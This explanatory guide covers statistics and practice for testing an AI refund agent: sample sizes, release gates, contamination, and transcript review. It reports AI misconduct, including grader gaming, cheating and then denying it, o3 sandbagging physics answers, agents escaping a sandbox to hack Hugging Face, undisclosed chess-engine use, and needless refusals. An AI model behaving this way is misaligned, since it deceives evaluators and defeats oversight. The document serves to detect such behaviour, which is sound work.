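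They tried the method on simulated data and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. When its assumptions held, the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to plain averages, but with narrower intervals. It also showed differences that averages don't. For example, a group of models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but their results on each question were fairly consistent across attempts. On the argument task, more of the variation came from repeated attempts at the same question.

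The mixed model's extra precision depends on the assumption that item difficulty follows a bell curve, which might not hold if most of the shop's items are easy and a few are impossible for the agent. With only one or two versions, it is enough to average each item's runs and calculate the standard error from those 200 averages. A mixed model becomes more useful once the shop has results from a dozen versions, because the shop can then use it to find items that look far harder than they should, which may have wrong answer keys.

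Published figures on how much agents vary often cover only benchmark accuracy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents in 12 setups, running each setup ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst scores for each setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement typically takes nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These run counts don't account for the choice of tasks, so a one-point gain established by 36 runs on these 500 tasks might not appear on another 500.

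### Comparing two versions

Suppose engineers rewrite the agent's instructions, and its pass rate falls from 80% to 76% with one run per item. If the shop treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 3.0²), or 4.1 points. The four-point drop is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

But the shop ran both versions on the same 200 items, so it can compare them item by item. Suppose 14 items that used to pass now fail, six that used to fail now pass, and the other 180 have the same result as before. If the new instructions made no difference, each of the 20 changed items would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would then be about 0.12. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test, and `binomtest(6, 20)` in Python's SciPy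 library performs it.

The balance between new failures and new passes matters more than the number of items. Eight new failures and no new passes would also be a four-point drop, but the p-value would be 0.008. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with only 20 items. Eight improved and one got worse, which gives a p-value of 0.04.

The head of customer service would be wrong to conclude from a p-value of 0.12 that the two versions are equally good. The item-by-item comparison has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from a drop of 8.3 points to a rise of 0.3. An engineer should still read the 14 new failures.

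Before running a comparison, the shop can calculate how many items it needs:

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

Here δ is the smallest drop worth detecting and V is the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores on an item. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version runs once per item and 10% of items change score, V is about 0.098, and detecting a four-point drop takes about 480 items.

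Miller uses the same formula to argue that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that requires 969. The example mistakenly sets V at 1/9, but the variances and correlation it assumes give 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727. The general point still holds, since 200 questions are far too few to detect the three-point difference in that example.

Repeated runs help more when comparing two versions than when estimating a pass rate. An item that is hard for both versions lowers both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out of the difference, and variation between runs makes up more of what remains. For the shop, variation between runs accounts for 0.070 of the 0.098 variance. Running each version five times on each item cuts that 0.070 to 0.014, which lowers the smallest drop the shop can reliably detect with 200 items from 6.2 points to 4.1.

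Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern across many benchmarks. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models that each solve about half the questions must differ by 11 percentage points for the result to be significant if the evaluator treats their scores as independent. Either comparing the models question by question or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

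The number of runs needed also depends on how large the difference is. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated a single coding task and estimated that detecting the benefit of a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each model, while telling the agents apart on one model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent. Those figures are for one task, so they don't show how many runs the shop needs on each of 200 tasks.

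### Ruling out a rare failure

Suppose the agent makes no late refunds in 300 independent runs. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The 95% upper limit after n clean runs is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. To claim the same 1% limit with 99% confidence, the shop would need about 460 clean runs.

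A limit of 1% may not be reassuring. If customers ask for refunds on 2,000 old orders a year, a 1% limit allows 20 late refunds, or £800 at £40 each. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Only runs in which the failure could happen count. If 30 of the shop's 200 items involve an order more than 30 days old, a clean result on one run of each gives a limit of about 10%. Five runs of each of 60 such items are weaker evidence than 300 independent runs. For example, an agent that always fails on requests about gifts could pass all 300 runs because none of the 60 items involves a gift. For failures like that, the limit is closer to 5%.

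A test run with no failures is stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much 520 trials without a failure should lower the odds that a system has a given failure rate rather than half that rate. The odds fall by a factor of about 14 when the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by a factor of only 1.3 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

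Provoking very rare failures is more efficient than waiting for them in ordinary trials. Kaur imagines a test that an unsafe system fails 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single clean result then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 ordinary trials could at a failure rate of 0.1%. The shop could write items in which the customer pleads, threatens to complain or falsely says that a manager has approved the refund. The failure rate on these items won't match the rate with ordinary customers. The items are useful only if a sound agent usually passes them, because a test that nearly every agent fails can't separate good agents from bad ones.

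If the agent makes a late refund, the engineers should find the cause, fix it and restart the count for the new version.

### Setting the release gate

A simple release gate might require the agent to pass all 50 tests in a set. If a sound version passes each test 99% of the time, independently of the others, it passes all 50 only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), so the gate would block about four in ten sound releases.

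After a few of these false alarms, engineers will want to rerun failed tests and accept any success in three tries. This removes almost all the false alarms, but it also makes the tests much less likely to catch real problems. If the agent handles a task correctly only half the time, its test will now pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875), even though half the customers with that problem would still get the wrong result.

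Requiring several successes works better:

| Rule for each test | Chance that a sound version passes all 50 | Chance that a test with a 50% pass rate gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one run | 61% | 50% |
| Pass at least one of three | over 99.9% | 87.5% |
| Pass at least two of three | 98.5% | 50% |
| Pass at least four of five | 95% | 19% |

Passing four runs out of five is a reasonable rule for ordinary mistakes, such as a needless handoff to staff. Severe failures, such as leaking a customer's address, need their own hard limits, because four good runs don't make up for one leak. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, an agent that misses a safety minimum can't get approval, however high its average is.

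A limit of zero becomes stricter as the number of runs grows. An agent that pays late refunds in 0.1% of relevant runs will probably get through 30 of them without paying one, but it has about a 70% chance of paying at least one in 1,200. A team under pressure could improve its chances of passing by testing less, so the shop should fix the number of runs beforehand. If no version can meet the limit, adding a rule to the refund tool that rejects old orders is better than loosening the limit.

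The shop needs to decide how large a drop in the overall pass rate it will tolerate. If the limit is, say, four points, it is safer to pass the new version only when there is strong evidence that the drop is smaller than that. To check this, the shop subtracts the old pass rate from the new one, subtracts a further 1.645 standard errors of the difference, and checks that the result is above −4 points. A version whose true drop was four points or more would then pass no more than about 5% of the time. Blocking only statistically significant drops is less safe because it makes smaller tests easier to pass. With few enough items, almost no drop is significant.

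The rewritten instructions would fail this gate, since their score fell by four points before any allowance for chance. But the gate can also block good versions: one exactly as good as its predecessor would pass only 56% of the time with one run per item, and 86% with five. If the shop can't run each item five times, it has to allow a larger drop in score or accept more false alarms.

The fixed 95% pass mark that the shop chose at the start has a similar weakness. On 200 new items, a version with a true pass rate of 93% would reach it about one time in six. With three attempts, each on new items, its chance of passing at least once would rise to about 42%. Engineers should not resubmit an unchanged version to get a better score.

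The shop can put its rules in writing before the first run:

1. Any late refund or leak of customer data blocks the release, and no rerun cancels it.
2. Each of the 50 must-pass tests has to pass at least four of five runs.
3. The overall pass rate must be at least 95%, and the comparison with the previous version must rule out a drop of more than four points.
4. The harness repeats a run only if the provider's server or the harness itself failed, at most twice, and it logs every repeat.

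The other scores should prompt someone to read transcripts but not block the release automatically. If the shop tested each of its eight requirements separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, an unchanged version would set off at least one alarm about a third of the time, assuming the alarms are independent.

Evidence that such gates work is still limited. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for a language-model application that was used on more than 20 internal releases over four weeks. No version that passed had to be withdrawn later. Even if 20 versions had passed, the rule for rare failures would allow a true withdrawal rate of up to about 14%. The study also used the gate's own criteria to judge later behavior, so it could have missed faults the gate can't detect.

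### Scheduling the tests and paying for them

The full set of tests is too slow and expensive to run after every edit. Running 200 items five times each under all eight conditions (the original messages and seven changes, such as misspellings or tool timeouts) takes 8,000 runs. If a run costs 15p for the agent, the simulated customer and the model grader, the total is £1,200. If each run takes four minutes and 40 run at once, the full set takes about 13 hours.

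A more practical schedule has three levels:

| When | Tests | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each change | 30 items, one run each | 30 | £4.50 |
| Every night | 200 items in their original form and under one changed condition | 400 | £60 |
| Before each release | 200 items, five runs each, eight conditions | 8,000 | £1,200 |

The test after each change is meant to catch obvious damage. If an edit breaks one case in ten, a 30-item test has a 96% chance of including at least one broken case. The test should use only items that the agent has passed in every recent run, or engineers will spend a lot of time investigating random failures. The nightly test uses a different changed condition each night, so it covers all seven in a week.

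With 200 changes and one release a month, the shop would spend £900 on the small tests, £1,800 on the nightly tests and £1,200 on the full set. On days when nobody at the shop changed anything, it could save money by running only a few of the nightly items to detect changes by the provider.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of important cases and past failures after certain changes, including a new model or provider, new instructions and major updates to the system's documents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* sorts changes into those that cancel earlier results, those that need only a partial retest and those with no effect. For the shop, a new model should trigger the full set even if no release is due. A renamed field in the order tool might require rerunning only the test items that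 use it, and a new logo on the website needs no test.

The shop can also make the full set cheaper by keeping five runs for the original messages but using one for each changed condition. It then needs 2,400 runs instead of 8,000 and spends £360. If results vary as much as in the comparison of versions, the smallest drop it can reliably detect under a changed condition rises from 4.1 points to 5.3. The saving seems worth that for misspellings, but perhaps not for a payment tool that fails after paying, where the shop wants as many chances as possible to see a double refund.

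Adding items requires staff time as well as model fees. If writing and checking an item takes half an hour, 200 more items take 100 hours, while 1,000 extra runs of the existing items cost £150. Extra runs are therefore the cheaper way to compare versions, but the finance director's estimate will hardly improve without new items.

The harness should run the items with hard limits first. If the agent pays a late refund in the first 200 runs, the shop can stop there and save almost all of the £1,200. The shop should not stop early just because the results look good. A version that is ahead after 50 items may be ahead by luck, and a team that checks after every batch and stops at the first good score will approve too many bad versions.

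## Finding scores that do not mean what they seem to

More runs narrow the margin of error around a score, but they can't correct a score that counts the wrong things. If the refund agent passes items by breaking the shop's rules, 8,000 runs will give a precise pass rate that still includes those invalid passes. Other faults make an agent look worse than it is. Most of these faults leave traces in the stored transcripts, but someone has to know what to look for.

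### Test items seen in training

A model's training data may have included the test's questions or answers, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Evaluators call this contamination. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that training on a benchmark's format, not only its contents, can raise a score. Public benchmarks are most at risk, but private items can leak too. Whenever the shop tests a rented model, it sends its items to the provider, whose terms may allow training on them.

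The usual sign of contamination is a gap between scores on old items and new ones. Suppose the agent passes 94% of 200 items that staff wrote a year ago and 85% of 200 items they wrote last week. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 9-point gap, but the new items could be harder. To check, the shop can run the same agent on an older model whose training ended before staff wrote the old items. If that model passes about 80% of each set, the sets are probably similar in difficulty, and contamination is the more likely explanation. The shop should then report the score on the new items and retire the old ones.

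### Shortcuts that satisfy the grader

An agent can also find the answer during the test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this solution contamination. Keeping test items out of training data doesn't prevent it, because the answer may be on a website or in a file left in the test environment. Hamin and Edelman also describe grader gaming, in which the agent scores well without completing the intended task.

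CAISI used a model-based tool to search its old transcripts for models that had used published solutions or exploited the tests, and people confirmed each successful case. On 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 had used published solutions three times and o3 once. On 498 bug-fixing tasks, o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the bug in real use. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and none succeeded. These counts are minimums, since the tool may have missed cases. Several models also found the same loopholes in a third benchmark, which had only 15 tasks, so each loophole could shift a score by almost seven points.

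A NIST write-up from late 2025 defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood, because an unintended solution makes the score measure something other than what the test was meant to measure. Such solutions also make comparisons unfair to models that follow the instructions more closely.

Suppose the shop's refund tool requires the agent to tick a box confirming that it has seen a photo of the damage. An agent that ticks the box without asking for a photo pays the right amount and leaves the database as expected. It also finishes sooner than an agent that asks, and doesn't lose customers who can't provide a photo.

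Rates of cheating vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. This differs from earlier research that NIST cites, in which more capable models generally cheated more.

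An average over 25 scenarios can hide a weakness in one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%. Gray Swan also counts a broad range of behavior as cheating. In an example that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, which some engineers would call carelessness.

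Asking the agent whether it followed the rules is a poor check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks with clear rules. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

The shop can get better evidence from items that have no honest solution. If the customer says they have no photo and can't take one, the agent can't truthfully tick the box, so any refund on that item breaks the rule. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks for this purpose. The shop can also plant a shortcut that leaves a trace when used. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in a benchmark of computer tasks, so that code can detect cheating without a person or a model grader. The shop could leave a file of "expected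 refunds" in the test environment with every amount wrong by a few pence. An agent that pays one of those amounts has almost certainly used the file.

Some remedies are technical. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and allows only approved websites in its hacking tests. It also recommends removing files that reveal answers, preventing agents from editing anything that affects scoring, and adding checks hidden from the agent. Test environments also need strong isolation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of one and hacked the website Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

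Clearer instructions can also help. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to show its own ability at chess. In all 20 runs, the model used a chess program available in the environment and didn't disclose this in its final output. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", the model used the program in none of five runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, but that is far below 20 out of 20. The shop should tell the agent that it must see a photo before ticking the box. CAISI advises stating only rules that the evaluator intends to enforce, and marking runs that break them as failures. CAISI had itself forbidden agents to look up "any additional information" about a security flaw, although it considered some of that research legitimate.

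### Behavior that changes when the system recognises a test

A model may behave differently if something in its input suggests that it is being tested. Its score could then be too high, because it is more careful than it would be with customers, or too low. For example, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would count against it.

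The clues can be easy to overlook. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of harmful requests in which error messages showed the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark". The shop's test might have customers named Test One and Test Two, or 200 orders that all cost exactly £40.

The obvious sign that the agent has recognised a test is a remark about being tested in the transcript. The shop should also search real conversations for such remarks, for comparison, because the agent may occasionally suspect a test there too. Finding none in the test transcripts is only weak evidence that the agent didn't recognise the test, because the Network warns that a model can do so without saying it. The Network adds that measuring this unspoken recognition is still an open research problem.

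A more direct check is to compare the agent's behavior on the same items with and without the suspicious details, or to compare test results with those of a supervised trial on real customers. If the agent falsely ticks the photo box in 2% of test conversations and 15% of similar real ones, the test is a poor guide to its real behavior, whatever the reason. The shop can then remove the clues, for example by writing names, prices and order numbers in the style of real records, though some clues may remain. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, by Abdullahi, reports that after finding these actions, UK AISI could not tell whether the agents understood that they were acting in the real world or believed they were still in a fictional scenario.

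### Refusals and crashes counted as failures

Suppose a customer who cut a finger on a faulty kitchen knife asks for a refund, and the agent refuses to discuss injuries. The customer gets no refund, so the shop is right to count this as a failure. But if the engineers conclude that the agent can't apply the refund policy, they will rewrite the wrong instructions.

Some refusals are hard to spot because the agent never states them. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on hacking puzzles and found agents that called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of these cases, so the team had a language model sort transcripts into four groups: no refusal, refusal followed by real progress, avoiding the task without saying so, and outright refusal. Keyword searches can also flag transcripts that contain no refusal,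 such as those in which a refund agent politely says "sorry".

How to handle refusals depends on what the test is meant to measure. A shop that wants to know what customers will experience should keep counting refusals as failures and report them on a separate line. To measure what a model can do, an evaluator should retest the refused items after rewording the task or getting access to the model without its safeguards.

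Crashes need different treatment, because they may have nothing to do with the agent. Signs of a crash include timeouts, empty tool replies and runs that end at a limit. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some benchmarks. They also cite a hacking test in which performance rose by 10% after researchers installed missing software. An engineer should check whether the test environment or the agent caused the fault, since only a fault in the environment justifies a rerun.

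A system can also score low because the test limits its time or text, even if it could do the task with more. Kirgis and colleagues mention hacking tests in which scores kept rising as agents used up to 50 million tokens. The shop should use the same limits in the test as on the website.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems. Saturation shows when every recent version scores close to the maximum, or close to a lower ceiling caused by faulty test items.

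The shop can calculate whether the test leaves enough room to detect an improvement. Suppose the current version passes 196 of 200 items, with one run each, and a new version passes all 200. Only four items changed, all in the same direction, so the p-value is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 0.125. Even a perfect version can't show a statistically significant improvement at the 0.05 level on this test. For that, the current version would have to fail at least six items, which would give a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.03.

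The test can still detect a version that has become worse, so the shop should keep it for that purpose and write harder items for comparing good versions. Conversations that went wrong on the website are a good source of these items. But some went wrong by chance, and the current version might handle them correctly on a second attempt. The shop should therefore run both versions on the new items, because counting the original failures against the current version would make almost any replacement look better.

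### Reviewing the transcripts

The review by Dubois and colleagues combines the practices of UK AISI, CAISI and other evaluators. It starts with people reading transcripts, because nobody can write a search for a fault they haven't thought of.

Suppose the refund agent passes 180 of 200 conversations, or 90%. Staff read a random sample of 60 passes and all 20 failures. They also read every surprising result, such as a pass in very few steps, a pass on a hard item by an agent that fails easy ones, or an item whose result changes from run to run. They should keep the surprising results separate from the random sample, because only the random sample can show how common a fault is among the passes.

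Next, they name and define each fault, and an engineer writes a search for it. Searching for fixed words or events is enough for some faults, but others need a scanner, meaning a language model that reads transcripts to look for one kind of behavior.

| Fault | Search | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Photo box ticked without a photo | Code looks for an image before the refund | The customer sent a link to a photo |
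| Needless refusal | Model-based scanner | The policy required a refusal |
| Crash | Code looks for error messages and missing replies | The agent recovered from the error |
| Agent mentions a test | Word search, then a model-based scanner | The customer wants to test a kettle |

CAISI found it useful to begin with scanners that flag too much, since people can discard false alarms but won't see the cases a scanner misses. Its scanners became more reliable when it told them whether the run had passed, described the intended solution, and gave examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It also had several models review each transcript, and where they disagreed, the rule was often unclear. A scanner should cite the message that contains the fault so a person can check it quickly.

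Staff then check the scanner as they checked the model grader, by labelling transcripts without seeing its verdicts. The labelled set must include some transcripts the scanner did not flag, to show what it misses. Comparing the labels with the scanner's verdicts gives its precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (the share of faulty transcripts it flags).

Published results range from excellent to poor. Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner put 99% of 400 transcripts in the same one of the four groups as a researcher did. But the team changed a definition after seeing the errors and compared the scanner with the same set again, so the final version had no independent test. Kirgis and colleagues had two models look for failures caused by τ-bench's airline tasks rather than by the agent. Compared with the team's own verdicts, the models' recall was 92% and 96%, but their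 precision was only 66% and 73%. The team checked the tasks after the models had flagged some, which may have influenced its verdicts. A second group of people agreed with the team on 41 of the 50 tasks, so the verdicts themselves were uncertain.

Long transcripts are much harder to check. Meta's HackBench contains 169 records of research agents that cheated, and models have to find the cheating, which is typically a single command in a record with a median length of over a million characters. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether an agent cheated at all, and a refund conversation may have only 20 messages, so the shop can expect better results, but it still has to measure them.

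How accurate a scanner must be depends on its purpose. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when the aim is to find a rare, serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, people can check every alarm, so the priority is to miss nothing. Correcting a score requires controlling both missed events and false alarms.

### Correcting the refund agent's score

Suppose 12 of the 60 passing transcripts in the random sample contain a refund for which the agent ticked the photo box without a photo. The database was right each time. The shop has decided that such runs should fail, so it multiplies the pass rate by the share of passes that were sound:

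0.90 × 48/60 = 0.72

The corrected score is 72%, with uncertainty from two sources: the choice of 200 items and the choice of 60 transcripts. The standard error is:

√(0.8² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.9² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 60) = 0.049

The 95% interval is therefore about 62% to 82%. Almost nine-tenths of the variance comes from the second term, so reading more transcripts would narrow the interval far more than running more items. At three minutes each, staff could read the other 120 passes in six hours.

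Code is quicker for this fault. The engineer writes the search and tries it on the 60 labelled transcripts. It finds all 12 violations and raises two false alarms, both because a customer had sent a link instead of an image. The engineer fixes this and has staff label 40 passes that nobody has read. The search results match their labels on all 40, though the search could still be wrong on up to about 7% of transcripts. The search then flags 34 of all 180 passes, which leaves 146 sound passes out of 200, a score of 73%. If the search makes no errors, the interval narrows to about 67% to 79%.

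Some failures can also be mistakes. If three of the 20 were crashes in the test environment, the shop reruns them. If two then pass legitimately, the score rises by one point. Correcting only the wrongly counted passes would make the agent look worse than it is.

Before blaming a fault for a high score, the shop should compare how often the fault occurs in passed and failed runs. A shortcut that appears only in failed runs did not inflate the score, though it may still be dangerous. Before comparing two versions, the shop also has to rescore the previous version's transcripts with the same search, as it would after changing the grader.

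Counting a specific fault separately can reveal differences between models that the pass rate doesn't show. In 13 airline tasks, simulated customers pressed agents to break the company's policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models were about equally likely to pass a task five times in a row. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, but the shop's customers will ask for exceptions too.

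### Private and regularly renewed items

Keeping test items private makes it harder for a model to learn them in training and for engineers to tune a system to them. In July 2026, NIST launched *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a public programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, in an environment NIST controls. Organisations can contribute a dataset and a task, and developers can volunteer models. NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

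The programme is still small. It began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and with results from one model (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tests but cautions that current results may not carry over to other data or tasks. The shop would learn almost nothing from a good score there about how a model handles refunds, so it needs its own blind items. One person could keep 100 of them where the engineers can't read them and release only the overall score.

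Private test items also become less reliable with use. Engineers learn a little about what works from each reported score, and each test of a rented model exposes the items to the provider. The shop could replace a quarter of the items every three months with cases from recent conversations. It should run the current version of the agent on both the outgoing and incoming items, so that it doesn't mistake a change in difficulty for a change in the agent.

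Keeping a test private makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, discovered that agents could find information about later versions of the code. The benchmark's maintainers had published transcripts, so other people could work out how much this had affected the leaderboard, as CAISI describes. Gray Swan keeps its 25 scenarios private, so outsiders can't examine them and have to trust the company's judgement of what counts as cheating.

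Evaluators can recover some of that scrutiny. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative part of a test and withholding the rest, or at least publishing the settings and the review method. Kirgis and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators controlled access to transcripts with sensitive details removed. The shop could invite an outside tester to read its private items under a confidentiality agreement, and publish old items when it retires them. Publishing retired items would do little harm, but any errors outsiders find in them would come too late to affect releases already approved using those items.

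## What human judges find that automated tests miss

The refund agent's corrected score of 73% still reflects only the faults that someone at the shop thought to look for. To find what automated scores miss, several researchers have given the same AI work to an automated grader and to people who know that kind of work well, and the people accepted much less of it than the grader did.

### Code that maintainers would reject

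The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified counts a model's change to a software project as correct if it passes the project's tests. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers, the people in charge of those projects, would accept such changes. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. METR didn't tell the maintainers where any change came from.

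The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change is bad. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Before this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 34.9 points below test scores. After it, they were 24.2 points below. (METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected. It had maintainers look at 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change on only one task.)

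The adjustment is rough. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes. If that made them more lenient, 68% is too high and the real gap is smaller. Even so, these uncertainties are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes passed the tests but had bugs or didn't fix the reported problem. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which the core functionality didn't work. They accepted only a few more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet,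 though far more of Opus 4's rejected changes were faulty only in style. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might remove many of the faults. The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The maintainers worked without their normal automatic checks, but METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Some evidence suggested that test scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, but METR calls it weak, and the pattern was reversed in one of the three projects.

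METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier and much smaller study, found a wider gap between test results and human judgment. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and found none ready to accept. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and in one the main function was wrong. Fixing them would have taken an estimated 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a person needed to do such a task from scratch.

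With only four changes, reviewers would reject all of them about 6% of the time even if half of all such changes were acceptable. The tasks were also larger than those in the later study (over 500 changed lines on average, compared with about 17), and the reviewers counted missing tests as a fault. The 2026 figures are more reliable.

### Work that a client or employer would send back

Similar gaps appear outside programming. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects such as floor plans, advertisements and ring designs. People compare each result with a professional's version and decide whether a client would accept it. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described an attempt to replace these people with an AI agent that opens both versions and inspects them. The Center set the agent's threshold on four older models, so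 that it accepted about as much of their work as people had, roughly 3%. Then it tried the same judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It would have helped someone choose a model, but would have badly misled anyone using it to decide whether the work was good enough to sell.

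One project shows how the error can arise. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, untextured 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to see how crude the model is, and current agents still operate 3D software poorly. Part of the inflation may also come from the newer agents' workflow, in which a second AI agent criticised each draft and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. An AI had therefore already approved much of the work before the judge saw it.

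In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI argues that benchmarks are mostly limited to tidy tasks with definite answers because evaluators need to run them quickly and often. Ho gave AI models three tasks from his own job and asked whether he would use the results. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article that looked acceptable at first. After about 40 comments from Ho, the draft still had so many small errors that he preferred to start again.

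Another task was to copy an article to a newsletter site. At one point, ChatGPT's browser agent had its cursor over the button that would have sent a post with invented footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. The post wasn't sent, so a check of the final state would have recorded no problem, but Ho noticed the risk because he was watching.

Epoch has since turned this idea into a regular evaluation. Its graders use a rubric of what they would require from an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task, so the score is not the share of work that was usable. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22% of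 runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Even the best benchmark results therefore didn't mean Epoch could hand over the work.

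These results apply most directly to work like Epoch's. The October round had just 11 tasks, all from one organisation that writes about AI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A different kind of business, such as an online shop, can more safely reuse the method than rely on the scores.

### Asking the people who use the system

Experts judging finished work can still miss what happens to the person using a system. NIST's ARIA pilot (the name stands for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) collected both points of view. NIST (2025) describes tests of chatbots with three jobs: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning trips. There were three kinds of test:

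- model testing, which sends a fixed list of questions
- red teaming, in which people try to make the chatbot break its rules
- field testing, in which people use it for a purpose of their own

Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, judging, among other things, whether the chatbot had revealed something forbidden or withheld something allowed. The red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires, in which field testers rated how accurate and satisfying the answers were and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

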